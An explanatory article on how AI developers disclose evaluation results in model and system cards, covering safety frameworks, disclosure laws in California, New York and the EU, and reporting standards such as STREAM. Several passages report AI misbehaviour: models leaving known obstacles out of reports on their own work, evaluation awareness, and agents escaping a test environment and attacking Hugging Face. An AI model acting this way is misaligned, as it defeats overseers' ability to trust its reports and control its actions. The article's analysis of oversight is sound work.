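# Why AI developers publish or withhold evaluation results, and what model cards are expected to disclose

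## What are model cards and system cards?

A model card is a document in which an AI developer describes a model's intended uses, test results and known limits. A system card is a longer document that also covers the model's safeguards (refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, account monitoring) and gives the developer's assessment of the risks. Large developers now tend to release one or the other with each new model. People outside the company depend on it to learn the results of the developer's evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards work.

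The company that builds the model also runs or commissions most of the tests and writes the document. It decides which results to publish, within limits that lawmakers in California and the European Union have begun to set.

### The 2019 proposal

Nine researchers, eight of them at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018). They argued that anyone releasing a trained model should attach a one- to two-page record of how it performs. They presented the paper at a conference in January 2019, and people usually cite it by that year.

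Companies were then selling models for face detection, criminal justice and comment moderation with very little documentation, and serious errors were discovered only after the models were in use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and her collaborators later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Other industries had already dealt with similar problems. Makers of electronic components supply datasheets that list performance under different test conditions. Car safety testers began using crash dummies with typically female features after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts.

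The proposed card has nine sections:

- Model details: who developed the model, when, which version it is and what type.
- Intended use: the uses and users the developer had in mind, and the uses that are out of scope.
- Factors: the groups of people, the instruments (a camera, say) and the environments across which performance may vary.
- Metrics: the measures of performance, the decision thresholds and the method for estimating uncertainty.
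- Evaluation data: the datasets behind the test results, and why the developer chose them.
- Training data: the same information about the data the model learned from, where the developer can give it.
- Quantitative analyses: the results themselves.
- Ethical considerations: sensitive data, possible harms and the steps taken against them.
- Caveats and recommendations: whatever remains, including further tests that someone ought to run.

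The paper's main demand is in the quantitative section, where developers are expected to break results down by group, by condition, and by combinations of groups. The reason for including combinations comes from a failed lawsuit against General Motors in 1976. The company hired white women as secretaries and Black men for the factory, but the judges reasoned that it could not have discriminated against Black women because it hired many women and many Black people.

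Mitchell and colleagues demonstrated the method on a model that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. The measures they reported included the false discovery rate, which is the share of the model's "smiling" labels that are wrong, and the false negative rate, which is the share of smiling faces that the model misses. These are FP / (FP + TP) and FN / (FN + TP), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for other groups, and the false negative rate was higher for men as a whole. A single accuracy figure for all faces would have hidden both differences. The card also noted that the model had not been tested by race or skin type, because no public dataset of smiles carried those labels, although earlier work had found errors related to both.

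The proposal let developers withhold a good deal. They did not have to reveal proprietary training techniques, and if the training data was confidential, they could limit disclosure to basic facts about how it was distributed across groups. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledged a larger weakness, which is that a card's accuracy depends on the honesty of the people who write it. They thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that any standard format could prevent misleading accounts of results, whether intended or not. They wanted outside audits and adversarial testing alongside the cards.

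### From model card to system card

A model card describes one model, but a product often combines several models with software that doesn't use machine learning, and sometimes with human reviewers. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, a paper from Meta by Procope, Cheema and colleagues, proposed the system card to cover the whole system. It would include a diagram of the parts, a model card for each model, and a worked example of one input passing through. In February 2022, Meta published a prototype for the system that ranks posts in the Instagram feed. The accompanying post, *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), gave the example of an image classifier, which does one job in a system that flags harmful content and a different one in a system that recommends posts. *Blueprints of Trust*, by Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), compares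 the model to an engine, which needs the rest of the car to go anywhere.

Meta's card was meant to explain a product to its users. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used the same name for something closer to a risk report. Its *GPT-4 System Card*, from 2023, draws on both earlier kinds of document and treats usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse as parts of the system. It compares an early version of GPT-4, with minimal safety measures, against the version that OpenAI launched. More than 50 outside experts helped probe the model for risks. Later cards described further safeguards for new products. The *DALL·E 3 System Card*, for an image generator, describes how classifiers screen users' prompts and how ChatGPT refuses some requests before they reach the image model. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, for a coding agent, covers the sandbox in which the agent works and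 the controls on its network access.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a clear example of the difference between a model and a system. It covers a single model released as two products. Fable is open to general use and has added safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has more permissive safeguards. A reader could not tell from the model's results alone how either product will respond to a request for help with a cyberattack.

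A developer may also document a model but not the product built on it. *AI System Disclosures*, from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, notes that Google had published a model card for its PaLM 2 model but no such document for Bard, the chat service that used it. The names of these documents don't reliably indicate their contents. Google calls its documents for the Gemini models model cards, and Microsoft publishes "transparency notes" that Sidhpurwala and colleagues treat as equivalent to system cards. Anthropic has mixed the terms within one document. The changelog of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a correction from "model card" to "system card" on page 13.

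### The kinds of result

The 2019 template suited models with one narrow purpose, such as detecting smiles. A general-purpose model can write code, give medical advice and carry out tasks on a computer. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) points out that the template has no dedicated place for safety evaluations or risk assessments. Developers have added their own sections, and the results in them measure rather different things.

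A capability benchmark measures how well a model does a set of tasks with known answers. Dhar and colleagues illustrate their proposed format with OLMo 2, a small open model. It scored 85.1 on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, after seeing eight worked examples.

A dangerous-capability evaluation works similarly, but its tasks are proxies for serious harm. OpenAI tested whether its models could use recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and V8, the browser's JavaScript engine, to run code of an attacker's choosing. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

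Other tests look at what a model tends to do when it has a choice. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter model Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their own work. Findings like this are harder to interpret than a benchmark score because a model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. OpenAI also saw more signs of evaluation awareness in the new Astra.

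Safeguard tests measure how well a model's protections resist attempts to get around them, for instance with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model break its rules. The two GPT-6.2 models resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests, and OpenAI then adjusted which requests they refuse. The same model can look alarming in pre-mitigation results, which come from testing it without its safeguards, and harmless in post-mitigation results, which come from testing it with them. Anthropic, for example, tested Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) without the additional safeguards it applies in production, according to its *System Card* (2026) for that model.

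Interpretability findings describe a model's internal computations rather than its outputs. For example, a researcher might find a pattern of internal activity that appears whenever a scenario looks like a test, even when the model writes nothing about tests. Developers have only recently begun to include such findings in their documents. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), which compares documents from five developers, lists interpretability studies only for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 documentation.

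### Safety frameworks and thresholds

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Developers now also use many of the tests in the card to show whether a new model has reached any of those capabilities. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to publish them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR's survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), found twelve published policies by December 2025. Nine contained capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without new protections.

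OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model at High could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI commits to having adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at Critical could open a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development too. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningfully more help towards creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. In the card, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI judged that both GPT-6.2 models had reached Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, and that only Astra had reached High for AI self-improvement.

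These are judgements, and it can be hard to follow how a developer gets from the scores to a verdict. In one exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave teams of specialists difficult scientific problems and had graders rate their reports. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its second threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns novel weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards in a newsletter, agreed with the decision but complained that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what number would have changed it.

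Microsoft defends the qualitative thresholds in its framework, arguing that they allow flexibility while understanding of these risks is still developing. xAI and Magic rely more on numerical benchmarks. Flexibility is a fair reason not to fix a number in advance, but it means readers need the underlying results and the developer's reasoning to check a conclusion. A developer can publish the conclusion without either.

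### From test to publication

Developers have to decide which tests to run before they have any results to publish. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm and which the company uses to set its thresholds. Developers may never test for risks outside their frameworks. According to METR's survey, Meta's framework covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks but not automated AI research, which most of the other frameworks include. The framework alone therefore gave Meta no reason to measure that capability, though Meta may have done so anyway. When a card has no result on a subject, readers usually cannot tell whether the developer never ran the test or ran it and withheld the result.

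The next choice is which checkpoint to test. A checkpoint is a saved version of the model, and it may differ from the released one. METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released version. The testers may be the developer's own staff or a third-party evaluator, meaning an outside organisation. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes external evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research alongside the company's own.

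Irregular, an outside firm, ran a cybersecurity evaluation in which GPT-6.2 Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems. One flaw let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system without permission. OpenAI assessed its cybersecurity evidence against the framework, rated the model Critical, and tightened the default restrictions on high-risk requests. According to Infobae, the public summary names neither the operating system nor the technique. The flaws are still in responsible disclosure, the practice of telling a product's maker about a flaw and withholding the details until there is a fix. Full publication would have given attackers a working method, so the redaction has an obvious justification, and the summary still disclosed the finding itself.

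Selective reporting is harder to detect. OpenAI disclosed that it had "cherry picked" the example outputs in the GPT-4 card to illustrate particular harms. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat two earlier models on all the cyber evaluations "we report in this system card". That claim does not cover tests that Anthropic may have run but not reported, though nothing in it suggests that there were any.

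A system card can also change after publication. Anthropic first wrote that the only data from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles, that it had used to train Claude Opus 4.5 was the public training set. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for that model corrects this to a reshuffled mix of the public training and test sets. The model may therefore have trained on some of the public test puzzles. Anthropic also replaced its chart of scores on the public test set with scores from a semi-private set that it had kept out of training.

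## What do laws and public commitments require developers to disclose?

Developers first made voluntary promises to publish their safety results. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York later made some disclosures compulsory. Unlike the promises, the laws carry penalties, but in some ways they require developers to tell the public less.

### The voluntary commitments

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more joined that September. The companies promised to publish a report for every significant new model they released to the public. Each report would cover the safety evaluations the company had run, the model's important limitations, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

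The companies promised to report evaluations of dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose", and each company would judge that for itself. The promise applied only to models more powerful overall than the models then on the market, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. It also set no deadline, so when Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model in 2025, critics could accuse Google of breaking the spirit of the promise but not of missing a deadline. The companies meant the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and it isn't clear whether a state law would count.

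The commitments companies made in Seoul in May 2024 are mainly about safety frameworks. The companies agreed to set thresholds for severe risk, explain how they would keep models below them, and be publicly transparent about how they carried this out. But a company can withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if it would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". It should still share more detailed information with trusted parties, including its home government, as appropriate.

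The commercial exception was new, as the 2023 promise on public reports exempted dangerous information but not business secrets. The Seoul companies also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess their models, which a company could satisfy by writing that no outsiders do. They repeated the promise to report capabilities and limitations, but not the 2023 promise to report test results. There is no penalty for breaking either set of commitments, or the White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026.

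### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. The legislature found that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently, and that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was needed. The law made reporting mandatory but did not set standard tests or a common format for the results.

The law applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. That total includes later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The duties that matter most for evaluations apply only to large developers.

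Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before, or at the same time as, it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must give:

- the developer's website and a way to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages and types of output it supports
- its intended uses, and any general restrictions on them.

A company with revenue of $400 million could train a model above the computing threshold and comply without publishing any test results. A large developer must also disclose summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how much third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all of this in a model card or system card.

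The law requires "summaries" but does not require scores, the number of attempts, the prompts and tools that testers used, or the names of the evaluators. A large developer might argue that a statement that the model stayed below a threshold is a sufficient summary of its results. A court could decide that this is not detailed enough, but the text does not set a minimum level of detail.

The subject matter is also narrow. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes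 bias, which the 2023 commitments covered. On a plain reading, it also excludes a cyberattack that a human hacker directs with a model's help.

The developer's own choices narrow the duty further. A developer has to summarise only the assessments it conducted under its framework, so results from its other research may never have to appear. The framework must also explain how the developer decides when it has modified a model enough to need a new report, so each company initially sets its own test for which updates count.

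Under SB 53, a developer does not have to publish a report on a model that it uses only internally. The requirement applies once the developer deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party for purposes other than mainly development or evaluation. Large developers must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

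Developers must also publish their frameworks, including how they approach "using third parties" to assess risks and safeguards. The law does not require them to hire third parties. An earlier draft would have required outside audits every year from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. A California Assembly committee analysis described the bill as a "light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

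### What developers may redact in California

A developer may redact its published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The rule does not require the developer to send that version to the state.

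This is stricter than the Seoul exception because readers learn that something is missing. But it only covers information that a developer removes from a document. If a company writes a short summary that never included the detailed scores, it could argue that it has redacted nothing and owes no explanation.

The law prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Employees who work on serious safety risks can report violations to the Attorney General, and developers may not retaliate against them for it.

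SB 53 sets a maximum civil penalty of $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue to collect it. For a company just above the revenue threshold for large developers, that is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty applies to large developers that fail to publish a compliant document, make a prohibited statement, fail to report an incident or fail to follow their own frameworks. Smaller frontier developers also have duties under SB 53, but the penalty clause sets no civil penalty for violating them.

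### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers to give different information to three audiences. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market by that date into compliance. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue.

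The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, has access to the most information. Article 53 requires developers to document how they tested a model and what the results were, and to give the office this documentation on request. For a model with systemic risk, the documentation must describe the evaluation criteria and metrics, the results and any adversarial testing, and the developer must also report serious incidents to the office.

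Firms that build products on a model get a different file, which must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. It covers matters such as how to integrate the model, what inputs it accepts and what uses the developer permits. The Act's list of minimum contents for this file does not include safety evaluation results, so a hospital software company, for example, might not learn how the model did on a test of dangerous capabilities.

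The Act requires developers to disclose even less to the public. They must publish a summary of the content they used to train the model, but they do not have to publish evaluation results.

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in July 2025, adds detail for the companies that sign it. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

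Companies that sign the safety chapter must send the AI Office a Model Report when they put a model with systemic risk on the market, although they can sometimes send the full report up to 15 business days afterwards. The report must explain why the company considers the risk acceptable, describe its evaluations and give the results. It must also include at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can interpret the results independently. Companies must include reports from external evaluators where confidentiality terms allow, and a company that used no external evaluators must explain why.

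The public version of the Model Report is a summary, which signatories publish only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. It must contain high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. Companies can remove anything that would weaken those safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Unlike California's law, the clause does not require them to describe or justify what they removed.

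Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power on August 2, 2026 to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have gone further than California's SB 53. It would have prohibited developers from deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to keep test records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and the 2026 amendments replaced most of that text with language close to SB 53.

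As amended, the Act uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law. Large developers must publish a framework and, when they deploy a model, summaries of their risk assessments, their results and the role of third-party evaluators. The Act differs mainly in enforcement. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

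The table compares what developers must hand over, and to whom.

| Promise or law | Who receives it | What developers must provide | Results, summary or process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 (voluntary) | Public | Safety evaluations and results of adversarial testing | Results, except those too dangerous to publish |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 (voluntary) | Public | Risk thresholds and how the company applies them | Process |
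| SB 53, all frontier developers | Public | Release date, languages, uses and restrictions | None of these |
| SB 53, large developers' frameworks | Public | How the company assesses and manages risk | Process |
| SB 53, large developers' transparency reports | Public | Risk assessments, results and third-party involvement | Summary |
| SB 53, internal use by large developers | Office of Emergency Services | Assessments of catastrophic risk | Summary |
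| EU AI Act, technical documentation | AI Office, on request | Testing process and results | Results |
| EU AI Act, downstream documentation | Firms building on the model | Capabilities, limitations and integration | Description of the model |
| EU AI Act, public duty | Public | Content used for training | Summary, with no evaluation results |
| EU Code, Model Report | AI Office | Evaluations, results and sample outputs | Results |
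| EU Code, public version | Public, where necessary | Risk assessment results and safeguards | Summary |
| RAISE Act, large developers (from 2027) | Public | Risk assessments, results and third-party involvement | Summary |

As written, the 2023 promise asks companies to publish more about their test results than any of the laws do, but California's law sets a deadline and lets the state penalise a large developer that misses it. In Europe, officials can see detailed results, but the public can't check whether they review them.

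### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release.

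OpenAI denied any violation. It said the framework requires the extra safeguards only when a model combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the model's system card. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy evaluations, and that its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

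There is one dispute about what the framework means and another about what the model can do. On the first, Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. SB 53 allows a large developer to change its framework, but if the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI described its statement in the system card as a clarification, which would not trigger that duty. The Midas Project replied that any clarification should have come before the release.

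OpenAI acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That makes it hard to accept OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-5.3-Codex did not meet the framework's standard without seeing the proxy scores. It doesn't prove that the model met the standard, since a model can lead a benchmark and still fail at very long tasks.

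The ambiguity may be of limited help to OpenAI, because SB 53's good-faith exemption covers misleading statements but not failure to comply with a framework, which is a separate ground for a penalty. A court would still have to decide what the framework required, and vague wording gives a company more room to argue that it complied. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets companies choose their own safety plans and mainly requires them to follow those plans and be honest about them.

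The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. The complaint therefore remains an allegation by outsiders, and the company disputes it.

### The lawsuits of November 2026

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over a different matter. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on September 29, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

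The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and monitoring. It also alleges that OpenAI told Attorney General Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI's responses to subpoenas consisted of public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri disputed this, telling CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem and that the suit singled it out over something every major lab has found. No court has ruled on the claims.

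Bonta brought the case under California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, along with injunctions and any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The $2,500 penalty is far below SB 53's maximum for a single violation, but the total depends on how many violations the state can prove.

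SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, which include losing control of an agent only if this causes death, injury or catastrophic harm. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore lose control of agents many times without causing physical injury and conclude that it need not report this. The public will see only anonymised and combined information about reported incidents, in a yearly state report starting in 2027.

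Private groups have also sued under the Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which Public Citizen and two other organisations joined, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. The plaintiffs want a court order rather than damages. They could not have sued for SB 53's civil penalties because only the Attorney General can seek them.

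### How California is putting its law into practice

Supporters of SB 53 describe its approach as "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that policymakers who act too early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease that problem by generating evidence. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies check what they claim.

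The statute covers disclosure in much more detail than verification. It specifies what companies must publish and gives the Attorney General power to sue, but it does not direct any state agency to test models or to compare a company's summaries with its underlying results. Ziosi and her co-authors conclude that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also treat some basic questions as open, including which companies the rules should cover and how detailed the frameworks should be. A more precise framework would have left less room for the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

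The report's contributors know these institutions well, partly because some of them now work there. The report discloses that one writer has moved to the Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic, and one adviser to OpenAI. It presents SB 53 as a first step and notes that the law has already inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois, which add an audit requirement.

Eight days after the Carnegie report came out, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for going further, which he had asked a panel of four outside experts to advise on. Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists the main proposals, which include baseline standards set by the state and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. SB 53 currently lets each developer set its own thresholds and decide how much to involve outsiders.

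The panel's proposals include state standards for transparency and safety and a 48-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents, CalMatters reported in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees, who may know about results that a company chose not to publish.

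Under recommendations described in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed auditors would give state regulators their unredacted findings. This would bring California closer to the European model, in which officials can see results that the public cannot. It would also address a gap in SB 53, under which developers keep the unredacted versions of their documents themselves. The recommendations will not be binding unless the legislature turns them into law. Legislators can introduce new bills when they return to Sacramento on December 7.

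## What must a report say before an outsider can judge a result?

Suppose a developer reports that its model completed 60% of the tasks in a biology evaluation. If there were 20 tasks, the model completed 12, and it might have completed 9 or 15 of another 20 tasks of the same kind. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. For 12 successes in 20 tasks, the interval is about 39% to 78%.

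That range comes from Wilson's formula, which suits small samples:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate (0.6), n is the number of tasks (20), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If the developer considered a model dangerous above 50%, this result could not show whether the model was above or below that threshold. A score of 120 out of 200 is also 60%, but its interval is about 53% to 67%, which is entirely above the threshold.

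In November 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached a threshold in its safety framework that concerns AI doubling the pace of the company's own AI progress. Mowshowitz objected that the estimated speed-up was 1.88 times, with a 95% interval of 1.62 to 2.28, so Anthropic could not rule out a doubling. The interval doesn't establish a doubling either, but a reader who saw only the 1.88 estimate could not tell that one was possible. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledged the day after the release that it had met the threshold, though it based this on what it expected from future models.

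A confidence interval covers only chance variation in which tasks were in the test and how the model performed on them. Test conditions, such as the number of attempts allowed, can matter more. Suppose a model has a 25% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. If testers allow ten attempts and count any success, they will record the problem as solved 94% of the time. The 94% figure is more relevant to an attacker who can check each answer and try again, and the 25% figure to someone who has to trust the first answer.

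Tools, prompts and time can also change the score. Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance, and more of it doesn't always help. In its system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic first wrote that the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, at "max effort", but later corrected this to "high effort".

### The STREAM checklist

STREAM is a reporting standard for benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Tegan McCaslin and colleagues published it in 2025 after consulting people in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its checklist has 28 items in six groups, though at most 23 apply to an evaluation with a single grading method. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) reproduces the checklist in full.

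Developers should explain which capability the test measures and what threat it relates to. They should state which results, if any, would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and include one example question with its answer. Readers could then see whether the 20 tasks required the model to recall facts or to work out why an experiment had failed.

**Test construction, grading and scoring.** Developers should report the number and format of the questions, the scoring method, and how they wrote and checked the grading criteria. If people graded the answers, developers should describe the graders and the process, and report how often the graders agreed. If a model did the grading, they should identify the model and any changes made to it, describe the process, and state whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other automated graders. On a 20-question test, disagreement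 over three answers could move the score by 15 percentage points.

The **model elicitation** group covers the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, any adjustments made for them, and the elicitation techniques. Safeguards matter because a model that refuses half the questions may score badly even if it could have answered them correctly.

Developers should report a model's performance using representative statistics, such as the average and best scores, along with the uncertainty and the number of runs. They should also report results under other conditions. For example, if the score drops from 60% to 30% when testers remove the model's search tool, that shows how much of the score depended on the tool.

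Readers need a baseline to interpret a score, because 60% is more worrying if specialists average 30% than if they average 90%. Developers who compare a model with people should report who those people were, how they were recruited, what they scored, how their test differed from the model's, and what was done to get their best work. Developers who make no human comparison should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and offer and explain another point of comparison.

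Developers can explain how they interpret the results once for the whole report. They should state their overall conclusion about risk and connect it to the evidence. They should also state what evidence would have changed that conclusion, and whether they recorded this before the test. Finally, they should predict how near-future models will perform, state how long staff had to interpret the results before deployment, and describe any notable disagreements about what the results meant.

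A developer could satisfy every item and still have a badly designed test or a dangerous model, but outsiders would have enough information to argue about it.

### STREAM applied to three model reports

 

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard. The reports were published between April and June 2025 and were among the most detailed available. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship models, or too little about chemistry and biology to compare. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the study measures how closely existing reporting practices matched the standard, and any gaps were not broken promises to follow it.

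For most evaluations, two authors separately marked each item as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Only one author made the first assessment of the Gemini report, for lack of time. An evaluation needed a minimum set of details for partial credit, and all or most of a longer set for full credit. A developer that withheld details because they were sensitive could still get credit if a third party had vouched for them. The authors settled disagreements in meetings, occasionally by majority vote, and then invited each company's safety team to object.

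Reed and colleagues took the best example of each item from any of the reports and found that developers had at least partially satisfied 16 of 23 items and fully satisfied eight. No single evaluation satisfied as many. OpenAI's best-documented evaluation at least partially satisfied 11 of 20 applicable items, while another in the same report satisfied 8 of 22. The best in Anthropic's report satisfied 11 of 23, and the best in Google's satisfied 5 of 19.

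Much of the missing information was easy to supply because another developer had already published the equivalent. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model troubleshoots laboratory protocols. Google reported confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported expert scores but no confidence intervals. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's chart, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison favors the model on the virology test because the experts had taken a harder version.

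The o3 report shows how much a test's format can matter. OpenAI used a version of the virology test with one correct choice per question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models on a version that required them to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology, when the easier format may have been unable to show the improvement. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI had not ignored it.

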